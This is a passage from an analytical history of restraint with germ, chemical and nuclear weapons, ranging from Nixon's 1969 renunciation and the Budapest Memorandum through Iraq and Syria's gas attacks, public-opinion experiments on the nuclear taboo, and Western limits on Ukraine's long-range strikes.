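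Ethics hardly appears in these papers. Kissinger raised it once, on 30 October, when he asked whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use germs first even if it could hide the fact. An official who had internalised a norm against using germs first would have said yes, but Spiers replied with his strategic scenario. Churchill had ordered his staff to ignore morality when they studied gas in 1944, but no similar order is known from 1969 that would explain the silence. The Council's staff did judge the "political costs" of keeping a full germ arsenal unacceptable, which suggests that they worried about other people's disapproval.

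Nixon publicly warned that germ warfare might cause global epidemics and harm future generations, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). In private he called the treaty that followed "the silly biological warfare thing, which doesn't mean anything", as quoted from one of Gavin's books in Wellerstein's *Nixon and the bomb* (2013). But he valued the credit, and the day after the 1969 announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

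The baseline explains most of this decision, because nearly everyone involved except the Joint Chiefs thought the weapon was hardly worth having. The norm against germ warfare also contributed, mainly through public opinion, but there was little perceived military value for it to outweigh.

### A treaty without inspectors

Officials thought they could reverse the decision. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* advised that the country could quickly make germs for offensive use if research continued and the existing factory stayed ready. In the end the government destroyed its stockpile and converted the factories to peaceful work.

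The decision also meant that the United States had little to lose by supporting a treaty. Britain had proposed a ban on germ weapons earlier in 1969, and American officials worried that nobody could check whether others obeyed it. William Cargo of the State Department said this mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that the United States could then support the treaty for whatever it obtained from other countries. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning gas and germ weapons together but accepted a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1971.

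The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol had banned germ warfare, and members of the new treaty also promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs for hostile purposes, though they could keep small amounts for medicine and defence. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, President Ford called the convention the first agreement since the Second World War to eliminate an entire class of weapons when he signed the American ratification.

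The convention had no inspection system. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was breaking the convention from the day it came into force. In the early 1970s it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on germ weapons alongside the army's own sites. The programme became far larger than the American one had been, employing tens of thousands of people at its height, and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

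In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson thought this plausible for some years. In 1992 he took a team of scientists to the city, and they mapped where the victims had been on the day the outbreak probably began. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and animals had died much farther out along the same line. The team concluded in the journal *Science* in 1994 that the laboratory had released anthrax spores into the air.

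President Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had already admitted in May 1992 that the military caused the outbreak. Russia also acknowledged that the Soviet germ programme had continued after 1972, and Yeltsin ordered an end to it. Western governments already knew much of this from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who had defected to Britain in 1989, rather than from the treaty.

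Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. But a Senate committee exposed the CIA's stock in 1975, after Biopreparat had begun work, so the exposure could have given Soviet officials a reason to continue but not their original reason to start.

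The American decision made the convention possible, and more than 100 states signed it. But South Africa and Iraq, which both signed in 1972, ran secret germ programmes in the 1980s. The American example seems to have influenced what governments were willing to sign more than what they did when they wanted germ weapons. Soviet secrecy suggests that Moscow feared the reaction to an open breach, but secrecy also allowed the programme to continue for two decades. Negotiators later tried to add monitoring to the convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected their draft because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and wanted to protect defensive research and commercial secrets.

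### Whether the decision served American interests

Vannoy's warning partly came true, since the Soviet Union acquired a germ arsenal that the United States could not match. Critics of the decision can also argue that the Americans lost knowledge, because they stopped their own offensive work and had no right to inspect Soviet work. Nixon had promised in his written statement that intelligence agencies would watch for an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", but they did not establish the scale of the Soviet programme for many years.

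It is still hard to see what germ weapons would have added to the American arsenal. Officials had judged retaliation in kind too slow to be useful, and a Soviet germ attack would have left American nuclear missiles intact. The United States lost little by giving the weapons up, and doing so brought Nixon political credit and made it harder for poorer states to acquire them openly. The decision therefore made sense even though the Soviet Union cheated. But because the United States lost so little, the decision is poor evidence that a great power would give up a weapon it valued, or that its rivals would follow if it did.

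### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine had a stronger reason to keep its weapons because it feared Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, meant for long-range missiles and bombers, were on Ukrainian territory. On paper, this was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons were also there, but all of them had gone to Russia by May 1992.

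Ukrainian forces gradually took over the bases, but Moscow kept the launch codes. The former Soviet republics had agreed that the Russian president would decide on any launch together with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This gave Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, a political veto but no means of firing the missiles. Ukrainian engineers might have found a way around the codes, since Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. But the missiles were designed to reach the United States and were badly suited to nearer targets in Russia. Ukraine also had no factories to make or service warheads, which do not last indefinitely. Its position is therefore better described as close to nuclear latency than as a working deterrent.

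In July 1990, before independence, Ukraine's parliament declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and removing the weapons would also help to remove Moscow's officers. In May 1992 Ukraine promised to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. But Russian politicians were claiming Crimea, and many members of Ukraine's parliament had second thoughts. In November 1993 parliament agreed to give up only 42 per cent of the warheads and demanded compensation and security guarantees. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because no one else would protect it from Russia.

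The United States offered Ukraine economic aid, closer relations and money to dismantle the missiles, on condition that the warheads left the country. Russia offered fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine also relied on Russian oil and gas and could not pay its bills. In 1993 Russia reduced gas deliveries and pressed Ukraine to settle its debts by giving up its warheads and its share of the Black Sea Fleet. In January 1994 Kravchuk tried to reopen a deal that the three governments had almost finished. President Clinton, visiting Kyiv on his way to Moscow, warned him that backing out would seriously damage relations with the United States. Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the agreement in Moscow two days later.

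Ukraine still wanted security promises. On 5 December 1994, as it joined the NPT, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear state. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council, and they would consult one another if questions arose about the promises. American negotiators insisted that the English text say "assurances", because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine like the one NATO members have to one another. The last warheads had left for Russia by June 1996.

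The patron explanation fits this case best, although neither the United States nor Russia was Ukraine's protector. The United States had no protection to withdraw, so it threatened to withhold money and friendship, which the new state badly needed. Russia could cut off fuel. Calculation also helps explain the decision, since the arsenal was expensive, Ukraine could not fire it, and trying to seize control of it might have provoked Russia.

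The 1990 declaration is the best evidence for a norm, because Ukraine's parliament made it before anyone had offered to pay. But by 1993 many members were ready to abandon it, so few can have been firmly committed to it. Sagan argues that the NPT had changed what it meant to have the bomb, so that while France had joined a prestigious club in 1960, Ukraine would have joined outcasts such as North Korea and Iraq. That probably affected Ukrainian leaders, but becoming an outcast also meant losing Western aid, so it is difficult to separate the norm's influence from the patrons' pressure.

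Russia broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and other governments drew lessons about giving up nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight for Ukraine, and they sent weapons and money instead of troops. Nobody can know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have deterred the invasion, or whether Russia would have attacked in the 1990s to stop Ukraine from gaining control of the missiles.

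## Chemical attacks and opinion experiments as tests of the norms, 1980 to the present

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Geneva Protocol by the early 1930s, so each had promised the other not to use gas. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 expecting a short war, but by 1982 it was defending its own territory against a country with about three times its population. Iraq began using mustard gas in 1983. In early 1984 it added tabun, one of the nerve agents Germany had held back in the Second World War, and became the first state known to have used a nerve agent in battle.

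Iraq's army fought from prepared positions against infantry who attacked in large numbers and often had poor masks or none. Devereaux expects gas to remain useful in those conditions, and it did help Iraq. In April 1988 Iraqi commanders combined gas with artillery and tanks and retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days. Iran accepted a ceasefire that July, partly because its leaders feared gas attacks on Tehran. Iraq's experience is a serious problem for the view that armies avoid gas simply because it doesn't work.

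### The reaction to Iraq

Specialists sent by the UN secretary-general confirmed in March 1984 that Iraqi forces had used mustard gas and tabun. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until 1986. The United States publicly criticised Iraq in March 1984 and restored diplomatic relations with it that November. It also gave Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions, because it did not want Iran to win. However, Western governments began coordinating export controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons in 1985, after learning that their own companies had supplied Iraq.

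On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas and nerve agents on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish guerrillas had just captured. The attack killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. The State Department suggested that Iran shared the blame. In May the Security Council condemned the continued use of gas and called on both sides to stop. In September the US Senate voted for sanctions on Iraq, but the Reagan administration opposed them and they never became law.

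Governments disapproved of Iraq's chemical attacks, but almost none would give up anything to punish Iraq. Other states learned that a country could use gas and go largely unpunished. Libya and Syria enlarged their chemical programmes in the 1980s, and Iran started one. Judged by how governments reacted to Iraq's violation, the norm against gas was weaker in 1988 than it had looked in 1945.

### Why Iran did not reply in kind

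Iran suffered tens of thousands of gas casualties, but nobody has shown that it gassed Iraqi troops in return. Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister for the Revolutionary Guards, told the journalist Gareth Porter in 2014 that he had proposed developing chemical weapons and that the supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had forbidden it because Islam did not allow them. If his account is true, Iran is a rare case of a state that kept to an internalised norm while an enemy was breaking it.

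There are reasons to doubt Rafighdoost's story. It was convenient for Iranian officials, who in 2014 were trying to persuade the world that religion also barred them from building nuclear weapons. Iran also had no gas to use for much of the war. After joining the later ban on chemical weapons, Iran acknowledged that it had built production plants towards the end of the war. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander of the armed forces, told officers in October 1988 that moral teachings had little effect once a war became serious, and that Iran should equip itself with chemical weapons.

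Iran also had practical reasons to hold back. It was asking the UN to condemn Iraq, and using gas would have ruined its case. Iraq had a much larger stock and could have replied with heavier attacks. Religious objections and a lack of weapons may both be part of the explanation, since Khomeini's opposition would help explain why Iran began acquiring them so late. American officials accused Iran of some use of gas, and UN specialists examined Iraqi soldiers with mustard burns but could not determine whose gas had injured them. Joost Hiltermann, who investigated the accusations for his 2007 book *A Poisonous Affair*, found the evidence against Iran very weak.

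### Both sides in the Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked Iraq the following January. Iraq still had large stocks of mustard gas and nerve agents, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. It used none of these weapons against the coalition or in the roughly forty missiles it fired at Israel.

President George H. W. Bush had written to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, brought the letter to Geneva on 9 January and also warned that Americans would demand vengeance. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that this could mean nuclear weapons. In 1995 Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi minister who had heard the warning, told the UN's chief weapons inspector that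 Iraq had understood it that way.

Aziz's testimony supports the deterrence explanation, but the same warning did not stop Iraqi troops from setting more than 600 oil wells on fire. Gas was also less attractive than it had been against Iran. Coalition troops had masks and protective suits, air attacks had wrecked Iraqi supply lines, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Saddam may also have been saving the weapons. Iraqi officials told inspectors that commanders had authority to launch chemical and biological missiles if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad.

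Iraq's actions a few weeks later make fear the best explanation. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraqi helicopters had dropped sarin bombs on Shia rebels in March 1991. The government had the same leaders and weapons as in February, but its new enemy, unlike the previous one, could not destroy it. Iraqi officials also tried to hide the attack from the Americans, rejecting mustard gas partly because it was easier to detect.

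The United States considered nuclear weapons only briefly during the Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to have their use against Iraqi troops studied. Powell's small study group found that seriously damaging one armoured division spread across the desert would take many small warheads. Powell wrote that this left him in no doubt that such weapons were impractical, and he had the study destroyed. Tannenwald credits the nuclear taboo with much of this restraint, but American commanders expected to win without nuclear weapons, so calculation is enough to explain it.

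Bush's private decision about retaliation is harder to explain that way. According to Baker, Bush decided at Camp David in December 1990 not to use nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas, and to threaten the survival of Saddam's government instead. A nuclear reply might have deterred later users of gas, and Iraq could not have answered it in kind, so Bush gave up a possible advantage. He may have thought a nuclear reply wrong, feared the outcry, or expected that capturing Baghdad would be punishment enough. Iraq may have held back because it feared a nuclear attack that Bush had already ruled out.

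### A treaty with inspectors

In May 1991 Bush announced that the United States would give up using chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, once a treaty banning them took effect. This helped diplomats in Geneva finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, the convention forbids members to make, store or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation, and requires them to destroy their stocks.

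Unlike the germ weapons treaty of 1972, the convention also has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which members set up in The Hague, and they check military stocks and civilian chemical plants. Some 193 states have joined the convention. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Washington and Moscow held most of these agents, but neither had much use for them by the 1990s, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock in 1985. As when Nixon renounced germ weapons, a great power gave up a weapon it no longer valued, but this time there were inspectors to catch members who cheated.

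### Syria

The Syrian government built up chemical weapons mainly to deter Israel, and it had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when civil war began in 2011. In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using the weapons would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, while Doctors Without Borders counted 355 deaths in the hospitals it supported. UN inspectors who were already in Damascus to examine earlier attacks confirmed the use of sarin, but their instructions did not allow them to say who had used it.

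Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but the British parliament voted against joining him, and he asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September, Syria joined the convention, and ships carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014. Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, gave way to a threat of force and to pressure from Russia, his main arms supplier, so the bargain fits both the calculation explanation and the patron explanation.

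Assad's forces kept using gas. From April 2014 they dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria did not have to surrender but that the convention forbids anyone to use as a weapon. They had also kept or remade some sarin. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at the airbase that had launched it. After a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018, American, British and French forces struck three sites.

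By then Russia had stopped restraining its Syrian ally. It had sent forces to Syria in 2015, and in late 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's members empowered the organisation to identify attackers itself in 2018 and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019 and attributed about 98 per cent to the government. Reports of attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, but by then Assad had also regained most of the populated territory and had less reason to use gas.

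### The victims and the denials

Iraq and Syria both gassed people who could not retaliate in kind. Iraq gassed Iranians, Kurds and Shia rebels, but spared the coalition and Israel. Syria gassed rebels and the civilians around them but never Israel, although Israeli aircraft repeatedly bombed Syrian targets during the war. Neither leader had internalised a norm against gas. Italy and Japan followed the same pattern in the 1930s.

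Richard Price, the historian of the gas taboo, answers that a norm can exist even if some leaders break it, just as laws against murder exist even though some people kill. Syria's conduct fits this answer. It denied every attack, as a government would if it expected others to condemn it, and Russia blamed the rebels or called the evidence fake. Neither argued that sarin was a legitimate weapon, whereas in 1915 Germany's defenders had argued that chlorine was.

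Assad may also have denied the attacks out of prudence, since he knew that an admission might bring more missiles. But that doesn't explain why other states would fire missiles over gas. Syrian forces killed far more people, largely openly, with shells and crude barrel bombs dropped from helicopters, and no Western government attacked them for it. Western leaders had a selfish reason to treat gas differently, because they worried that terrorists might seize it, but the strikes by Trump and his allies were responses to particular attacks on Syrian villagers and did little to secure the remaining stock. Western governments therefore treated gas as worse for some reason besides the number of dead.

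The world responded more strongly to gas attacks in Syria than it had to Halabja, which suggests that the norm had grown stronger. States with little at stake used force, inspectors identified the attackers, and no government left the convention or began openly buying gas. Russia's own use of chemical agents, in Britain in 2018 and later in Ukraine, is a reason for caution about this conclusion. The norm led other states to punish Assad for using gas and led him to lie about it, but he went on using it.

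### Asking the public

American presidents who disliked the nuclear taboo believed that the public would enforce it against them. Since about 2010 political scientists have tested that belief with survey experiments, in which they give random groups slightly different versions of a story and compare the answers. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked about 750 Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance.

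When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to work, about half preferred the nuclear one. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared that it would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion was weak and had few features of a taboo.

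Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth, then devised a harsher choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks the United States, and more than 10,000 American service members have already died in the war that follows, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes it. The president can march on Tehran and lose another 20,000, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Sagan and Valentino presented versions of this choice to about 780 Americans in 2015.

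The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to an invasion of Iran. When the strike was a conventional bombing that would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred it. The difference of about 11 points roughly measures how much people minded that the weapon was nuclear. When the Iranian death toll was raised to two million, about 48 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike.

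Respondents were more forgiving of a decision the president had already made. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports about 60 per cent approval whether the nuclear strike killed 100,000 people or two million. Sagan told Stanford News in 2017 that Americans' support for protecting foreign civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

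This scenario is a demanding test of the norm explanation because it removes the other reasons for restraint. Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States has no patron. That leaves only the American lives that could be saved and the moral objection to using nuclear weapons. If the norm were a taboo, increasing the number of lives saved should make no difference.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports such a test with 2,957 American adults, recruited online in autumn 2024. Different versions of the Iran story varied how many American soldiers a nuclear strike would save. The table compares the results with the earlier ones.

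| Survey | What varied | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | Chance of conventional success: 90, 70 or 45 per cent | About 19, 39 and 51 per cent |
| Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario, 2015 | Iranian civilians killed: 100,000 or 2 million | 55.6 and about 48 per cent |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, strike killing 100,000 | American deaths avoided: from unstated to 40,000 | From 13.8 to 50 per cent |
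| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, strike killing 2 million | American deaths avoided: from unstated to 40,000 | From 14.8 to 35.9 per cent |

The steep rise means that many people were weighing lives, so for them enough lives could outweigh the norm. Even when the strike would save only 100 soldiers, more than 20 per cent chose it. But the averages also include a large group who may have been following a rule. With 40,000 American lives at stake, half the respondents still refused the smaller nuclear strike, and across the whole survey about 70 per cent of choices were for continuing the ground war. Some of those who refused cited the danger of escalation or imitation, and others said that killing civilians was simply wrong.

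Support was also lower in 2024 than in 2015, staying below the earlier survey's 55.6 per cent even with twice as many American lives to save. The war in Ukraine may have made nuclear weapons more frightening, but the samples differed too much to show a trend, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers and unusually well educated.

Support also depended on the options offered. Researchers asked one group to choose between the ground war and a nuclear strike killing two million, and 27.6 per cent chose the strike. When researchers added a second strike killing 100,000, total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40 per cent. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". An adviser could make a terrible option look moderate by including a worse one in a president's briefing.

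### Other countries and other arguments

*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review by Goddard and Larkin (2025), describes work by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino that found attitudes in Britain, France and Israel similar to those of Americans. Publics there preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, but supported nuclear ones that worked better. Schwartz (2024) found that people in the United States and India would largely tolerate nuclear use by a friendly country, which calls into question American planners' old assumption that foreigners would be much more hostile to nuclear use than the users' own citizens. If so, leaders who fear foreign disapproval may be overestimating it, at least among allies.

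Russians seem more reluctant. In a survey that Goddard and Larkin cite, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian respondents would not support even a demonstration nuclear explosion in an empty area. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that approval of nuclear use against NATO stayed about the same after the invasion of Ukraine, despite much official talk of nuclear strikes. But respondents had to imagine fighting an alliance that could destroy their country, so fear may explain their answers as well as principle does.

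People can want to keep the option of using nuclear weapons and also want to abolish them. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, based on a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, argues that the two positions are compatible ways of reducing nuclear danger. It is therefore risky to treat support for disarmament in a poll as proof of a taboo against using them.

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil*, asked 2,350 Americans and Britons about chemical and nuclear strikes. Respondents knew that nuclear weapons were more destructive, but they were more averse to chemical ones. They linked gas with rogue states and terrorists, and nuclear weapons with modern, powerful countries. These results are hard to explain by fear of the weapons' effects, and they support Price's claim that the stigma on gas comes from ideas about civilised states as much as from the harm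 it does.

Critics say the experiments make nuclear use look too easy. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons in the 2016 election campaign. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with questions about the laws of war and concluded that ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians did significantly restrain people.

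People in a real crisis would hear both sides, so Sagan and Valentino's 2025 article *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* paired arguments for and against nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* explains that most messages lost their effect once people read a reply. The exception was the warning that American use would set a precedent for strikes on the United States and its allies, which still reduced support. Legal and moral arguments did much less. The public's most durable reason for restraint is therefore close to the realist explanation, and it reappears in the 2013 and 2025 results.

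### Citizens and commanders

Presidents don't consult voters before using a nuclear weapon, so surveys of citizens are only indirect evidence of how leaders would act. The surveys test whether the public would punish a leader who broke the norm. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to restrain a president in wartime. But Eisenhower and Nixon held back partly because of what they thought the public would accept, and a mistaken belief about public opinion restrains a leader as much as an accurate one until polling corrects it.

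Officials may also differ from the public. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) ran parallel experiments on ordinary Americans, before and after the Ukraine war began, and on American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the subject gave answers closer to theirs. *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2022) likewise found important differences between German citizens and members of parliament.

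Logan's result is reassuring, since the people who would advise a president are the ones who hesitate. It doesn't show whether they hesitate out of principle or because they understand escalation better. The link between knowledge and reluctance suggests that they understand escalation better, though people who find the weapons repugnant may also read more about them. In the 1950s and 1960s, officers were often keener than civilians to use the bomb, so their reluctance today is not a fixed feature of the profession.

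Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War war games, in which American officials and officers played out imaginary conflicts. The games resembled a real crisis more closely than online surveys do, because the players faced an opponent and had to defend their choices to colleagues, although they knew that nobody would die. According to Goddard and Larkin, the players worried about retaliation and about gaining a reputation as warmongers.

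### What "Nuclear Shibboleths" objects to

Goddard and Larkin think the theory behind the surveys is a bigger problem than the samples. Researchers usually ask whether rational calculation or norms restrain people, as if each were a single factor. Under rational calculation, they combine the damage retaliation would do with its credibility, the likelihood that it would come.

The distinction matters because the severity of retaliation and its likelihood can move in opposite directions. Suppose a state could reply to a nuclear attack only by destroying cities, a harm of 100, and its enemy thinks there is a 5 per cent chance it would do so. The expected harm from retaliation is 5. Suppose the state then acquires small, accurate warheads that would do a harm of 20. If the enemy thinks their use is 50 per cent likely, the expected harm rises to 10, but if it thinks their use is only 10 per cent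 likely, the expected harm falls to 2. A theory based only on "fear of retaliation" cannot predict whether the new warheads would raise or lower the expected harm.

The American B61-12, a precise nuclear bomb, can explode with a force of as little as 0.3 kilotons, and its guidance may bring it within five metres of its target. The Minuteman III missile carries about 300 kilotons and typically lands 120 to 200 metres from its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that attacking China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, while precise weapons might kill as few as 700. They warn that fire and fallout are unpredictable and that any nuclear weapon used on a city would be devastating.

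Goddard and Larkin credit researchers on the normative side with separating the taboo on nuclear weapons from the rule against killing civilians. But both accounts treat norms as fixed rules that constrain people from outside. Goddard and Larkin add contestation, in which people argue over what a norm means and which of several norms applies.

| Mechanism | Why states hold back | Likely effect of small, precise weapons |
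|---|---|---|
| Cost | Retaliation would do terrible damage | Use becomes more likely, because each side expects less damage |
| Credibility | The other side would really retaliate | Use becomes less likely, because a limited reply is easier to believe |
| Taboo | Any nuclear use is wrong | Little change, because the weapon is still nuclear |
| Protection of civilians | Nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes more likely, because planners expect fewer deaths |
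| Contestation | Opponents of use win the argument | Depends on who persuades whom |

Their example of contestation is the drone. The United States had a norm against assassination, but once officials could strike a person from a distance with little risk, they defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians, using one respected norm to get round another. Advocates of a small nuclear strike could do the same, so a strong norm of protecting civilians might help weaken the norm against nuclear use.

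The criticism of the rational side is sound, and researchers could easily address it by varying the size and likelihood of retaliation separately. The Iran scenario varies neither, so we can learn little about deterrence from it. Contestation is harder to test because its supporters can explain any outcome afterwards by pointing to the argument that won. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* partly tests it by setting rival arguments against each other, but its respondents only read the arguments and did not have to make them.

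The ban on gas leaves less room for this kind of reinterpretation. The 1993 convention forbids chemical weapons in all circumstances, and its inspectors can establish that someone has used them, so Assad could only dispute the facts. The nuclear-armed states have accepted no equivalent rule. In 2017, 122 states backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state joined. An official who wanted to use a very small warhead against a remote military base could argue openly that it was lawful, and Sagan and the legal scholar Allen Weiner have written that American nuclear weapons are "not necessarily indiscriminate".

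## Deep strikes, chemical agents and nuclear threats in the Ukraine war, 2022 to 2026

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine had given up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s in return for promises that did not oblige anyone to defend it, so it fought a nuclear power with conventional weapons, many of them from the United States and Europe. These suppliers did not want to fight Russia themselves, so they limited what Ukraine could hit with the weapons.

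### Missiles with conditions

President Biden's government limited Ukraine's strikes inside Russia because it feared they would lead to a war between Russia and NATO, which is the calculation explanation. Ukraine accepted the limits because it could not replace American weapons, which is the patron explanation. Its leaders had less reason to fear escalation, since Russia was already bombing their cities, and they kept asking for permission to strike back.

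In June 2022 the United States supplied Ukraine with HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, and rockets that reach about 80 kilometres. Ukraine promised not to fire them at Russian territory. Washington withheld ATACMS, a missile for the same launcher that can fly about 300 kilometres. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained that President Biden did not want to head towards a third world war. The Wall Street Journal later reported that American technicians had secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire the longer-range missile.

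In May 2023 Britain sent Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which have a range of more than 250 kilometres, on condition that Ukraine did not use them on Russian soil. The United States sent a shorter-range version of the ATACMS missile that autumn and the 300-kilometre version in spring 2024. Ukraine could fire these missiles at occupied Crimea, which Western governments regard as Ukrainian, but not into Russia.

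Russia exploited the gap in May 2024, when it attacked the Kharkiv region from staging areas on its own side of the border. Biden then allowed Ukraine to fire the shorter-range rockets at Russian forces just across the border, and Germany gave similar permission for its weapons. In November, after North Korean soldiers joined the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, Biden also permitted ATACMS strikes inside Russia. Ukraine fired the missiles at an ammunition depot in the Bryansk region on 19 November and used Storm Shadow against Kursk the next day.

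President Putin had warned in September that such strikes would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia. On the day of the first ATACMS strike he signed a revised nuclear doctrine, which treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it. Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none, and Russia notified the United States about half an hour before the launch. Putin wanted to frighten Western governments but did not want them to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

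Critics of Biden's caution conclude that the Russian threats were empty and that the delay badly hurt Ukraine by giving Russia time to move aircraft out of range. Defenders reply that Russia tolerated the new weapons because they arrived slowly, one at a time. The record fits both views, since nobody tried sending everything at once. The baseline explanation also has some support. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, argued in September 2024 that ATACMS would not change the war, because most of the Russian aircraft dropping glide bombs were already out of its range.

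President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, had called the November permission foolish. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a review procedure designed by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had for months kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS into Russia. By then, permission mattered less than it had in 2022.

### Drones that needed no permission

Ukraine hit Russian bomber bases with converted Soviet drones in December 2022. From early 2024 it attacked oil refineries, some more than 1,000 kilometres from the border, with long-range drones it had built itself. American officials asked it to stop attacking the refineries. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told senators that April that the attacks could disturb world energy markets and that Ukraine would do better to hit targets that directly affected the fighting. Ukraine continued the attacks while keeping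 to the conditions on American missiles, which Washington could withhold.

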